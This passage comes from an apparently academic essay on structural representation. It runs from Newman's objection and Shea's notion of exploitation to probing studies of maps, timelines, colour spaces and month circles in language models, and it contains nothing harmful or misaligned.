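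Most authors now prefer homomorphism because isomorphism is too strict. Maley (2026), in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, imagines a thermometer whose column moves in one-centimetre steps from 0 to 100. It has 101 possible heights, but there are infinitely many temperatures, so the two can't be paired one to one. Isomorphism also rules out two vehicles representing the same thing. Mallory used to define structural representation by a form of isomorphism, but in *Formats of representation in large language models* now calls the ban on such duplicates "a very strange condition". Language models would violate it, since the vector for "Cairo" differs from one sentence to the next while the city stays the same.

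Another reason goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Resemblance is symmetric, but representation usually isn't, since a valley doesn't represent the map that represents it. Isomorphism is also symmetric, whereas homomorphism need not be. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, points out that this solves only part of the problem, because everything is homomorphic to itself and we don't normally think that a map represents itself.

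### From matching to representing

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out actions before taking them. Such a model need not look like what it models. As Morgan recounts, one of Craik's examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that works in the same way as a tide in certain respects.

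Chris Swoyer gave this idea a general form in 1991. He defined a structural representation as one whose parts stand in relations that mirror those among the parts of the thing represented, so that people can reason about the thing by reasoning about the representation. Robert Cummins went further and argued that this match is what gives a representation its content. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie stressed that the resemblance is between relations, which answers the old objection that a mental image of an orange is not orange.

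Others require more than a structural match. Facchin (2024) says in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* that the most popular account today is Paweł Gładziejewski's, which takes its four requirements from ordinary maps. The vehicle must be structurally similar to its target, and its user must be able to exploit the similarity. The vehicle must also work when nothing currently connects it causally with the target, and the user must be able to discover if it is wrong. Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski have argued that the similarity is a cause of the user's success, because improving or worsening the match changes how well the user does.

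The standard biological example comes from the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. Some neurons in a rat's hippocampus, called place cells, fire only when the rat is in a particular place. One cell may fire in the top right corner of a box and another halfway down the left side. Shea points out that this sensitivity is not yet a map. The cells are not arranged in the brain the way the places are arranged in the box, and a rat could treat each cell as a separate signal, for instance by learning to pull a lever whenever a certain cell fires.

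The map-like structure comes from how the cells affect one another. As the rat explores, cells for neighbouring places fire in succession, and the links between them probably strengthen, so that later one tends to activate the other. When the rat rests, or pauses before setting out, its place cells fire in sequences that trace routes through the box. Some of these sequences lead to a spot where the rat has found food before, or has only seen someone put food. Current evidence suggests that rats use these sequences to plan. In Shea's simplified version, several sequences run from the rat's present position to the food, and the rat takes the route whose sequence finishes first. This works only because cells that readily activate each other correspond to places that are close together. Shea concludes that when one cell activates another, this represents that the two places are near each other.

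### Newman's objection

Philosophers worried about matching structures long before place cells were discovered. In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon describe a history by Mazviita Chirimuuta that links structural representation in neuroscience and AI to structuralist movements in early twentieth-century mathematics, physics and philosophy. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we can know the structure of the world beyond our perceptions but nothing about its intrinsic character. The mathematician Max Newman soon showed that, if Russell was right, we know almost nothing about that world.

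Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, observed that any collection of things has any structure you like, provided it has the right number of members. We can prove this for the four towns, using a key, a coin, a button and a stamp:

1. Pair the four objects with the four towns in any way at all, and write g(v) for the town that goes with object v.
2. Define a relation T among the objects by stipulating that T(v, w) holds exactly when R(g(v), g(w)) holds.
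3. Then g is an isomorphism, because the condition it has to meet is simply the definition of T.

If the key goes with Dill, the button with Cress, the stamp with Birch and the coin with Alder, then T puts the objects in the order key, button, stamp, coin. This order doesn't depend on their sizes, weights or positions. T is only a list of pairs, but on Russell's definition any such list is a relation. There are 24 ways to pair four objects with four towns, and each gives a perfect match.

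So saying that a brain or a network depicts the valley because *some* relation among its states matches the valley is saying only that it has enough states. The same is true for something as large as India. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade, a parade ground in London, already corresponded to India's settlements, mountains and rivers before the British surveyed the country.

Newman still held that a claim about structure is informative when it concerns a definite relation that we have identified independently. Isaac defends isomorphism on similar grounds. The ordinary orderings of the whole numbers and the fractions differ in structure, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions but no whole number between 2 and 3. Someone could invent a new ordering of the fractions that copies the order of the whole numbers, but this would not show that the ordinary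 orderings match. A defender of structural representation therefore has to say which relations inside a brain or network are relevant to the match, and why those and no others.

### Shuffled latitudes

A researcher who fits a probe is in a position a little like that of someone constructing Newman's relation, because she knows the latitudes before she chooses the weights. She can't choose just any relation, since a linear probe only produces weighted sums, but with thousands of dimensions this restricts her very little. Suppose she has vectors of 4,096 numbers for 50 cities. A perfect fit requires weights w₁ to w₄₀₉₆ that solve one equation for each city i:

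w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆xᵢ,₄₀₉₆ = latitude of city i

This makes 50 equations with 4,096 unknowns. They have a solution for any set of latitudes unless one city's vector is a weighted sum of the others, which is rare in such a large space. So she could shuffle the latitudes at random and still find a probe that fits every city perfectly.

The earlier toy model shows this on a small scale. Its vectors have two numbers each, so a probe can fit any two cities exactly. We can fit one probe to Oslo (4, 2) and Lima (−2, 2) with their true latitudes, and another with the two latitudes swapped, and then try both on the held-out cities, Rome (3, 2) and Nairobi (0, −1):

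| Latitudes used in fitting | Weights | Oslo | Lima | Rome (true: 42) | Nairobi (true: −1) | R-squared on Rome and Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 12, 6 | 60 | −12 | 48 | −6 | 0.93 |
| Swapped | −12, 18 | −12 | 60 | 0 | −18 | −1.22 |

Both probes fit Oslo and Lima perfectly. They differ only on Rome and Nairobi, where the second probe does worse than guessing the average.

Adding cities makes memorising harder but does not prevent it. When the labels are shuffled, an ordinary least-squares probe still has an average R-squared of roughly the number of dimensions divided by the number of items, measured on the items used to fit it. For the 39,585 places and 8,192 dimensions of the Llama-2 study, this is about 0.21, even though shuffling removes any real relationship between the activations and the labels.

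A probe that succeeds on held-out cities avoids Newman's objection because its weights were fixed before it was tested on them. Gurnee and Tegmark's score of 0.91 on held-out places is therefore evidence of a definite relation among the vectors, the kind of structural fact that Newman allowed. The score does not show whether that relation has any effect in the model.

### Exploitation

Shea's answer to the problem depends on what a system does with its internal relations. In his terms, a structural correspondence is exploitable by a system if it meets two conditions:

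1. The system's processing is systematically sensitive to the relation among the vehicles.
2. The corresponding things and relation in the world matter to the tasks that the system performs.

The system *exploits* the correspondence if the match also directly helps explain how it succeeds at those tasks. For Shea, this is enough to give the vehicles content. "Systematically" means that the relation has the same kind of effect wherever it occurs. For example, one place cell setting off another has to count as one step of a route, whichever two cells they are.

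To show what the first condition excludes, Shea mentions that processing in the hippocampus is not sensitive to the colour of the cells. Suppose that place cells differed slightly in hue and that, by chance, cells for neighbouring places had similar hues. The match would be real, and nobody would have had to invent a relation to get it. A scientist with a microscope could use the hues to work out the layout of the box. But no neuron responds to another neuron's hue, so the match does not help the rat, and the hues represent nothing. Similarly, a probe could find a direction in a language model that the model does not use, even if the probe does very well on held-out cities.

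This rules out Newman's own construction, because listing pairs is enough to create a relation but doesn't make a rat's brain respond to it.

The problem is harder to solve on the side of the world. Even if we settle on the way place cells activate one another as the relevant structure, that pattern matches indefinitely many things besides the box. Morgan observes that a map of the New York subway might also match the connections among some neurons in your brain, though it surely doesn't represent them. Similarly, the rat's place cells might match some group of stars in the Andromeda galaxy. The philosopher William Ramsey replied that the rat's map is about its surroundings because scientists invoke the map to explain how the rat finds its way around them. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then have had no definite content until someone studied rats. Shea's second condition does better,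 because whether the rat gets its food depends on the layout of the box and not on the stars, whether or not anyone is observing.

But the second condition depends on more than structure. It requires a way to say what a system's tasks are, which is fairly easy for a hungry rat but much harder for a program that learned to predict text. Something else must also determine which cell corresponds to which place. For most place cells, Shea appeals to the fact that the cell fires when the rat is in that place. He allows that once some cells have their places, a new cell could get its place from its links to them, much as an unlabelled dot on a map gets its location from its distance to London.

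Even if we count only the correspondences that the rat exploits, some closely related interpretations remain. In an open box, the rat can run quickly between places that are near each other, so either distance or travel time would explain how it finds food. We could try to separate the two by putting a barrier across the box. Structural correspondence can therefore play a legitimate part in a theory of content when it is exploited, but we have to give up Cummins's hope of getting content from the match alone.

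### Maps and detectors

A thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends more as the room gets warmer, and the thermostat uses this to control the heating. It seems to exploit a structural correspondence between bend and temperature, yet few people would say that it contains a map.

Ramsey distinguished structural representations, which he accepted as genuine, from detectors, which he thought only pass on a cause, as a tap handle does. Morgan argues that no such distinction exists. He uses the psychologist C. R. Gallistel's account of structural representation, which requires a homomorphism that is maintained by causal links and used to guide behaviour. A fruit fly's heat-sensing neurons meet all three requirements, since their activity rises with the temperature and steers the fly away from extreme heat. Morgan accepts that structural representations may be genuine representations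 but denies that they are distinctively mental, because even plants have them.

Facchin held a similar view in 2021 and later withdrew it. Maley reports that Facchin came to think he had conflated different types of structural representation. Facchin's later paper distinguishes four types. One is a single vehicle with many parts, such as an ordinary map. Another is a set of vehicles that form an ordered range, such as the heights of a thermometer's column. The other two are computations whose steps mirror steps in the world, and states that change as their targets change.

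In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga argues that the two sides mean different things by "using a structural correspondence". The phrase can mean that a system uses each vehicle and the vehicles happen to form a matching structure, which is true of detectors. It can also mean that the system uses the relations between vehicles to deal with relations in the world, which most simple detectors do not do.

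Artiga illustrates the difference with crickets, whose hearing cells respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose such a cell fires 50 times faster when a bat is calling than when none is. If a drug raised this ratio to 100, but the cell still switched on and off at the right moments, the cricket would escape just as often. Its success therefore does not depend on this ratio. By contrast, a rat should choose worse routes if someone scrambled the links between its place cells.

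Honeybee dances are an intermediate case. A returning bee waggles more the further away the nectar is, so similar dances stand for similar distances. But on the usual description, each bee flies in response to a single dance, without comparing it to another. Shea (2023), in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, calls sets of representations like this merely organized. In a structural representation, a relation between vehicles has to carry content of its own, as the distance between two dots on a map does.

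The distinction changes how we should interpret a latitude probe. Researchers usually collect the vectors for Cairo and Oslo from separate prompts, so the model never processes those vectors together. A probe may put them in the right order, but that order could be like the order among bee dances, with the model using each vector separately. The model can use the relation between them only when both cities appear in the same text, as in the question "Is Oslo north of Cairo?"

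### Relations that attention can use

Attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, works by comparing vectors. A typical model has many attention heads, each with its own learned weights. A head uses its weights to turn one token's vector into a shorter list of numbers called a query, and another token's vector into a list called a key. It then computes their dot product by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A query of (2, 1) has a dot product of 6 with the key (3, 0) and of 3 with the key (1, 1). The higher the dot product, the greater the share of information that the head takes from the key's token.

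Mallory argues that this makes attention unusually powerful, because it lets the model use the relations between vectors to determine how much information flows. Mallory contrasts this with recurrent networks, an older design that compresses what it has read into a single vector and has no step for comparing the vectors of different words.

If this is right, language models can meet the first of Shea's two conditions, since their processing is sensitive to some relations between vehicles. But it may not be sensitive to the relation a probe has found. An attention head's weights might discard the latitude direction, for example, and attention compares vectors in the same way whether or not their relations match anything in the world.

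Mallory relies on a distinction between analogue and structural representation that Maley rejects. In a liquid thermometer, a standard analogue device, the column rises as the temperature rises. In a digital thermometer, the display changes from "14" to "15", but neither pattern of digits is itself greater than the other. Maley extends the account beyond one dimension with a black-and-white photograph, in which the grey at each point varies with the brightness of a point in the scene and the points keep their horizontal and vertical positions. A map preserves positions in the same way. Maley concludes that a map is analogue for the same reason as a thermometer, only in more dimensions, and that "structural" and "analogue" name the same kind of representation.

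Maley excludes relations like Newman's in a different way, by counting only the orderings that magnitudes such as height and temperature already have. Suppose we represent 0 °C by a height of 12 centimetres, 1 °C by 44 and 2 °C by 5, and then invent an ordering of heights that makes this mapping a homomorphism. For Maley, it is still not an analogue representation. His criterion seems too narrow, because some structures don't involve magnitudes. Newman explained sameness of structure with a map of acquaintances, in which dots stand for people and a line joins any two who know each other. The map preserves a structure, but being acquainted is not a matter of more or less. Neither is loving, and "Ann loves Bo" states the kind of fact that Wittgenstein wanted pictures to show.

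Mallory accepts Maley's case for homomorphism and agrees that the number of dimensions is irrelevant, but holds that a structural representation exists only where some operation works on the relations. A medium can gain dimensions without gaining any operation that responds to them. Maley would reply that this confuses a representation with the computations that act on it. A simple wind gauge and the Norden bombsight, a wartime aiming device with thousands of moving parts, both represent wind speed by a magnitude, although the gauge does very little with it.

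The dispute is partly about words, since Maley sets aside what makes something a representation and says that a homomorphism only makes it a candidate. Mallory's distinction is more useful for deciding whether a language model pictures anything, because it separates relations the model uses from relations that only a researcher can see.

### Matching words to things

In *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023), the computer scientist Anders Søgaard uses matching structure to answer Bender and Koller. He argues that a system could probably learn what words refer to from text alone. People everywhere write about roughly the same world, so concepts occur together in similar statistical patterns across languages, and across text and images. He conjectures that these patterns are enough to match words to things.

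Suppose, for example, that the octopus's internal layout of the island places three words, whose meanings the octopus doesn't know, at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from one another. On the island, the beach, the spring and the palm grove lie 300, 400 and 500 metres apart. There are six ways to pair the words with the places, but only one preserves the proportions between the distances. If the distances were all equal, both in the layout and on the island, all six pairings would fit. The method therefore needs a structure without symmetries, and a large vocabulary is likely to have few. Newman's objection doesn't apply, because the distances in the layout and on the island are fixed before anyone looks for a match. Researchers can test whether the two structures are similar enough.

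But the pairing requires both structures, and the octopus has only one. A researcher can line up a text model's vectors with those of a model trained on images, but the researcher makes that comparison and the text model gains nothing from it. If Søgaard's conjecture holds, it undermines the assumption that text contains too little to settle what words refer to. By Shea's standard, though, it would not yet show that the text model's own states refer to anything, because the model does not exploit the match.

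The match does not seem enough to fix reference by itself, without anyone using it. Another island somewhere else in the ocean might have a beach, a spring and a palm grove at exactly the same distances, and the octopus's layout would fit that island equally well. If the layout is about the first island, this is presumably because the people who sent the messages were walking around there.

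## Maps, timelines and colour spaces found inside language models

Søgaard's conjecture requires text to contain a layout that resembles the world's. Researchers found such layouts years before chatbots, using methods far simpler than a language model. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) compared the contexts in which the names of the 50 largest American cities appeared in newspaper articles, then placed the cities on a plane so that those with similar contexts lay close together. The cities' positions on this plane correlated with their real longitudes and latitudes. Counting which names occurred near one another gave the same result.

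Gatti and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spatial representations without spatial computations* that the earlier text-derived maps could not distinguish latitude from longitude or show whether north and south were reversed. The maps gave only the cities' positions relative to one another, so a researcher had to turn them to match an atlas.

Maps can be recovered from text even when the places are fictional. In *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, Louwerse and Benesh (2012) recovered the layout of Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Tolkien's characters walk from one place to the next, so the names of neighbouring places appear together.

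### Colour terms

How colours look seems even further from text than where cities are. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared the positions of colours in CIELAB with the vectors that BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models of the time, computed for single-word colour terms such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive". CIELAB gives each colour three coordinates, chosen so that the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people.

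They compared the two sets in two ways. The first checked whether colours that look more alike have more similar vectors. It involved no fitting, so it avoids the worry that a flexible probe could find a match anywhere. The second fitted a linear map from the vectors to the CIELAB coordinates, much as a probe does. Both showed a modest but statistically significant match.

However, the simpler methods, plain co-occurrence scores and fastText (a widely used static word embedding), did nearly as well. Warm colours fitted better than cool ones, and colour terms that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", fitted worse. Such phrases do not describe how anything looks, so they shift the word's vector away from its place among the colours. Loyola and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, also tested more subjective and abstract descriptions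 of colour and found a weaker match, with fastText again a strong competitor.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark's study, which appeared in 2023 and at a conference in 2024, was much larger. They trained probes on the existing Llama-2 and Pythia models but did not train any language models themselves, so any structure they found came from ordinary pretraining. (Williams mistakenly describes them as training the models on text about places and dates.) The map of world places came from one of six datasets. The scores below are for linear probes on the largest Llama-2 model, measured on held-out items.

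| Dataset | Number of names | What the probe estimates | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.89 |
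| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.75 |

The scores rose through the first half of the model's layers and then levelled off, and larger models generally scored higher. More flexible, nonlinear probes barely improved the results. Asking the model for a place's coordinates made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the score.

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves saw how a probe could score well without the model containing a map. Suppose a model records only which country a place is in, so that every place in Egypt has the vector (1, 0) and every place in Norway has (0, 1). A probe can give the first number a weight of 27 and the second a weight of 65, which are the average latitudes of the places in this small example:

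| Place | Vector | True latitude | Probe's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo | (1, 0) | 30 | 27 |
| Aswan | (1, 0) | 24 | 27 |
| Oslo | (0, 1) | 60 | 65 |
| Tromsø | (0, 1) | 70 | 65 |

The squared errors add up to 68, and the squared distances from the overall average of 46 add up to 1,512, so R-squared is about 0.96. But nothing in the vectors places Egypt south of Norway, because all the geography is in the weights, which come from the researcher's atlas. If the two weights were swapped, the probe would put Egypt in the Arctic. Like the card reading "Accident 12", these vectors fail the condition that arrangement carries content.

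To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe, then used the probe to estimate the positions of places in that country. If each country had its own unrelated label, the other countries would provide no information about the missing one. For each place, they calculated the share of other places whose estimated positions were closer to its true position than its own estimate was. Random guessing would give a share of 0.5. For the largest model, the share was 0.07 when the probe was fitted with other places from the same country and 0.16 when it was not. In plots, the probe appeared to put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong location.

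That is much better than chance, so the vectors for different countries are not unrelated labels. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence, because the model might instead have a hierarchy of labels, such as one for North Africa above the one for Egypt. When they left out a whole borough of New York City, the share rose to 0.43, which is barely better than guessing.

### The same probes on fixed word vectors

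Barenholtz's 2026 study turns this worry into a general test by running the same probe on vectors that no language model has processed. His scores of 0.50 to 0.59 for world places came from averaging the vectors of the words in each name, using three static word embeddings. The same method reached 0.42 to 0.57 for historical figures' year of death. His own probes on Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama-2 model, reached 0.87 for places and 0.78 for year of death, almost exactly the published values.

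To find out what information about location the fixed vectors contained, he looked for the words whose vectors were most similar to those of place names in each direction. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places to American universities such as UCLA and Purdue. Southern places were closer to "Madagascar" and "dengue". Together, these similarities give a probe a good deal of information about where a place is, even though none of the words is a coordinate.

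Averaged word vectors do not distinguish Athens in Greece from Athens in Georgia, so Barenholtz also tried entity vectors. These give each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles it shares links with. The table below compares the methods on the 5,984 held-out places that had an entity vector. The third column shows how well each method orders places within the same country, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

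| Vectors | R-squared (latitude / longitude) | Order within countries (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, a static word embedding | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Knowing which Athens is meant closes most of the gap in R-squared. The entity vectors match the R-squared of Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and for year of death they reach 0.80, close to Llama-2-7B's 0.82. But R-squared doesn't show how much less precise the entity vectors are. Pythia's typical error is about half theirs, so it must make some very large errors to have the same R-squared. Llama-2-7B's typical error is less than a third of theirs.

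An R-squared of 0.89 is also weaker evidence of a detailed map than it seems. Barenholtz tested a predictor that is given only a place's country and returns the average position of that country's places. It scored 0.96, higher than Llama-2, because nearly all the variation in the coordinates lies between countries, as in the example of Cairo and Oslo. When he replaced each of Llama-2's estimates with its average estimate for the place's true country, which removed all detail within countries, its R-squared for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93. For year of death, an even larger share of the variation lies between centuries, so the right century alone is enough for a score that rounds to 1.00. Within centuries, no set of vectors put people in even roughly the right order.

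The weak ordering within countries is probably due partly to the probe. A probe fitted to the whole world gains most of its accuracy from getting countries right and little from weaker signals. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's vectors everything that country membership could predict and fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe ordered places within countries better, with correlations rising from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. So the model does hold some of the detail within countries that distinguishes a map from a list of countries, and part of that detail has no counterpart in the static vectors.

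Finally, Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time. Every set of vectors failed, with an R-squared below zero for both coordinates (−0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2). When he left out a whole period of history, the language models kept a little predictive power, with an R-squared of 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, while the static vectors had none.

This failure is weaker evidence against an inner map than it looks, because the test is very severe. A probe fitted without the Americas has to estimate longitudes far outside the range it was fitted on, and a linear probe does this well only if the model's map is flat. If the map were shaped like a globe, a linear rule fitted to Europe, Africa and Asia would also fail on the other side. The failure shows that the model does not contain latitude and longitude as two straight axes that work for the whole world, but it may still contain a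 map of another shape.

Barenholtz draws a limited conclusion. He writes that he is not claiming that "language models necessarily lack internal models of the world". His point is that a good probe score, even on held-out items, doesn't distinguish such a model from a record of which words go together. The entity vectors are also an unequal competitor, since they start out knowing which place is meant, whereas Llama-2 has to work it out from the name. They come from Wikipedia, as do the lists of places. Llama-2-7B was the largest model he tested, and his method has no bearing on what happens when researchers intervene on a model's states. (He found much the same for published claims that language models represent pain and emotions.)

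### Why the months form a circle

Barenholtz's comparison shows that word associations contain a rough map, but not why they do. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. In its clearest example, the vectors for the twelve months in several language models lie roughly on a circle, in the right order, with December next to January.

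The explanation begins with a score for how strongly two words attract each other in text. Let P(i, j) be the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P(i) and P(j) the probabilities of the words separately. Then

score(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

The score is 0 if the two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and (3 − 1)/(½(3 + 1)) = 1 if they occur together three times as often. Earlier work had shown that training a static word embedding such as word2vec approximately amounts to finding vectors whose dot products equal these scores. So we can work out from the scores how the vectors are arranged relative to one another.

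Karkada and colleagues measured the scores in English Wikipedia, about 2.7 billion words, and found that the score for two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. April and May score about as high as September and October, and both pairs score higher than April and October. They call this translation symmetry, because moving every month along by one leaves the scores unchanged.

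For example, suppose the score is 0.6 for a month with itself and drops by 0.1 for each month of separation, reaching 0 at six months, the furthest apart two months can be. (These numbers are invented, and the real scores fall along a curve.) January's twelve scores then add up to 0.6 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) + 0 = 3.6, an average of 0.3. The average is the same for all twelve months. Subtracting 0.3 from every score moves the centre of the twelve points to the origin without changing their arrangement.

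Now put the months on a clock face with a radius of about 0.5, each 30 degrees from the next. The dot product of two points on a circle is the radius squared times the cosine of the angle between them, so for months k steps apart it is about 0.25 × cos(30° × k):

| Months apart | Score | Score minus average | Dot product on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
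| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.22 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.25 |

The last two columns nearly agree. A flat circle reproduces most of what the scores require and, in this example, accounts for 83 percent of the spread of the twelve points. The other 17 percent lies in further dimensions.

The symmetry helps explain why the months form a circle. If moving every month along by one leaves all the dot products unchanged, the arrangement must look the same after the move, like a clock face turned by one hour. Symmetry alone would allow other arrangements, such as steps of 150 degrees, which would put January almost opposite February. These correspond to waves that go round several times a year. Because the scores fall gradually as months get further apart, the slowest wave, which goes round once, has by far the largest share. In real vectors,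 the faster waves bend the circle into a saddle shape.

The same reasoning covers Gurnee and Tegmark's maps and timelines. Years don't wrap round as months do, so they form an open, curved line. Places vary in two dimensions. Karkada and colleagues took the 48 contiguous American states and assumed that the score for two states depends only on the distance between them. The main patterns this predicts, such as a gradual change from one side of the country to the other, resembled those in word embeddings and in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They also proved that, under their assumptions, a linear probe needs only the slowest few waves to estimate a coordinate fairly well. We should therefore expect probes for places and dates to succeed on any system whose vectors reflect how often words occur together. The proofs concern word embeddings, though, and the evidence that they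 extend to language models is that the shapes are similar.

### Blanking out the months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes from sentences that name several months, such as "open from April to October". Their abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together. In the experiment itself, they set the score of every pair of months to 0, the value it would have if months appeared together only by chance, and deleted no sentences. They then computed new 1,000-dimensional vectors from the altered table of scores.

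The months, excluding May for a reason explained below, still formed a circle in the right order. The dot products of the new vectors were also close to the original scores between months, even though those scores were no longer in the table.

The information survived because it was also in the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and with "beach" it is the other way round. Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable t, the time of year. Each word i has a season tᵢ at which it is most common:

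P(i given t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

Here g is a bump that is highest when t equals tᵢ. Suppose it is 0.8 times a cosine that completes one cycle a year, so a word at its peak is 1.8 times as common as it is on average. Over the year, two words that peak at the same time occur together 1.32 times as often as chance predicts, and two words that peak six months apart occur together 0.68 times as often. This happens because both words follow the seasons, even if they have no other connection.

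The table covers a vocabulary of 25,000 words, so it has 625 million entries, and the test changed only 144 of them. If the use of many words varies with the season, changing so few entries hardly affects the table's main patterns. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the order of the months, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, was not.

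Similar reasoning applies to categories. Nava and Wyart (2026) observe in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that words occur together more often the closer they are in a tree of concepts, in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Suppose "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" each score 1 with themselves, 0.4 with the other word on their branch and 0.1 with each word on the other branch. To find the strength of a contrast in the vectors, we add a word's scores with the words on its own side, including itself, and subtract its scores with the words on the other side. This gives 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2 for plants against animals, but only 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for birds against fish. The broad division is stronger whenever words score higher with the other words on their own branch than with words on the other branch. Nava and Wyart found this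 coarse-to-fine order in word2vec and in the vectors that Gemma uses to choose its output words. They conclude that a language model needs no special mechanism for hierarchies to show one.

### Structure of the text or structure of the world

These results can be read in two ways. The first is that the model has copied the structure of text, and its states match the world only because text does. Williams warns that a match with real colours or places could be a side effect of this copying. Pretraining rewards only word prediction, fixed word vectors already contain much of the structure, and Karkada and colleagues can derive the shapes from word counts. The method also works just as well for Middle-earth, where the text describes no real place.

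On the second reading, text carries the structure of the world and the model recovers it. "Ski" and "December" occur together because snow falls in winter, at least where most writers of English live, and not because of any rule of English. A system that has to predict text about skiing, harvests and hurricanes will do better if it tracks the time of year, which is a feature of the planet. Similarly, someone who has never left home but draws a map from travellers' reports has still drawn a map of the country. Middle-earth fits this reading too, since Tolkien wrote with a map and text carries the structure of what guided its author.

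The match alone can't decide between these readings, because vectors that match the text will also match the world if the text does, just as the groove of Wittgenstein's gramophone record matches both the score and the sound. The blanking test doesn't decide between them either. A defender of the second reading can argue that recovering a regularity from its scattered effects, as happened here, is much like inferring a cause. A defender of the first can reply that the recovery was a routine calculation on a table of word counts, with no separate step for working out the season.

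The two accounts make different predictions where word patterns in text don't match the facts. A model that copies which words appear together should have internal states that match those patterns, while one that recovers what the text is about should have states that match the facts, as long as the text as a whole contains enough information to correct the misleading pattern.

The month of May is a small example of this. "May" is also a verb, as in "it may rain", so the word appears in different contexts from "April" and "June". In static embeddings, its vector lies off the circle. In Gemma, it stays off the circle through all the layers when the model receives only the word "May", but after the words "The month of the year is", it moves towards its proper place over successive layers. A fixed vector cannot change with context like this. But the model only needs to tell a month from a verb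 to do it, so the result is stronger evidence against fixed associations than for a model of the world.

Years show the opposite. The curve of word vectors for years has kinks at both world wars. Those years were no longer than others, but Wikipedia has an enormous number of articles about them. In Gemma, the vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are unusually similar. The model reads numbers one digit at a time, so the similarity comes from the years' shared digits rather than their dates.

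The colours of objects give the firmest evidence for copying, though only in older models. People tend to mention what is unusual, so "black sheep" is a common phrase although most sheep are white. RWS's *Two Shades of Color Analysis in Language Models* reports that Paik and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 14 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They compared the colours the models associated with objects against the colours that texts mention and the colours that people report from experience. In every category, the models were closer to the texts. Those models are far smaller than current ones, which were trained on far more text, including many direct statements of what colour things are. On the second reading, this gap should shrink as models improve, while the first, in its simple form, gives no reason to expect that.

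Barenholtz proposes testing places in the same way, using items whose location differs from what their names and neighbours suggest, such as Moscow, Idaho. Suppose a model reads a paragraph about Moscow's potato farmers that doesn't mention Idaho or the United States. Its vector for "Moscow" should move to the American Northwest if the second reading is right, but stay near Russia if a simple version of the first is right. A defender of the first reading could reply that "potato" often appears with "Idaho". The more context-sensitive the associations we allow, the more facts they can track, and the harder it is to say what the first reading rules out. Barenholtz grants that his comparisons cannot distinguish a very rich record of associations from something of a different kind.

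Examining a model's vectors can't always settle whether they represent the world or how people write about it. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news hardly spreads and people go on writing "Warsaw". A model trained on their text would have the same internal states on either reading. Those states would be accurate if they represent how people write, but wrong if they represent Poland.

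## Whether a model uses the structure found in it

A model's states may match both Poland and how people write about Poland. On Shea's account, which of the two they represent depends on which match the model exploits, that is, which match helps explain its success.

### Causal sensitivity and success relevance

Williams splits exploitation into two questions that researchers can test separately. The first, causal sensitivity, is whether the model's later processing responds to the relations among the vectors. The second, success relevance, is whether the model does better at its task the more closely those relations match what they are supposed to represent.

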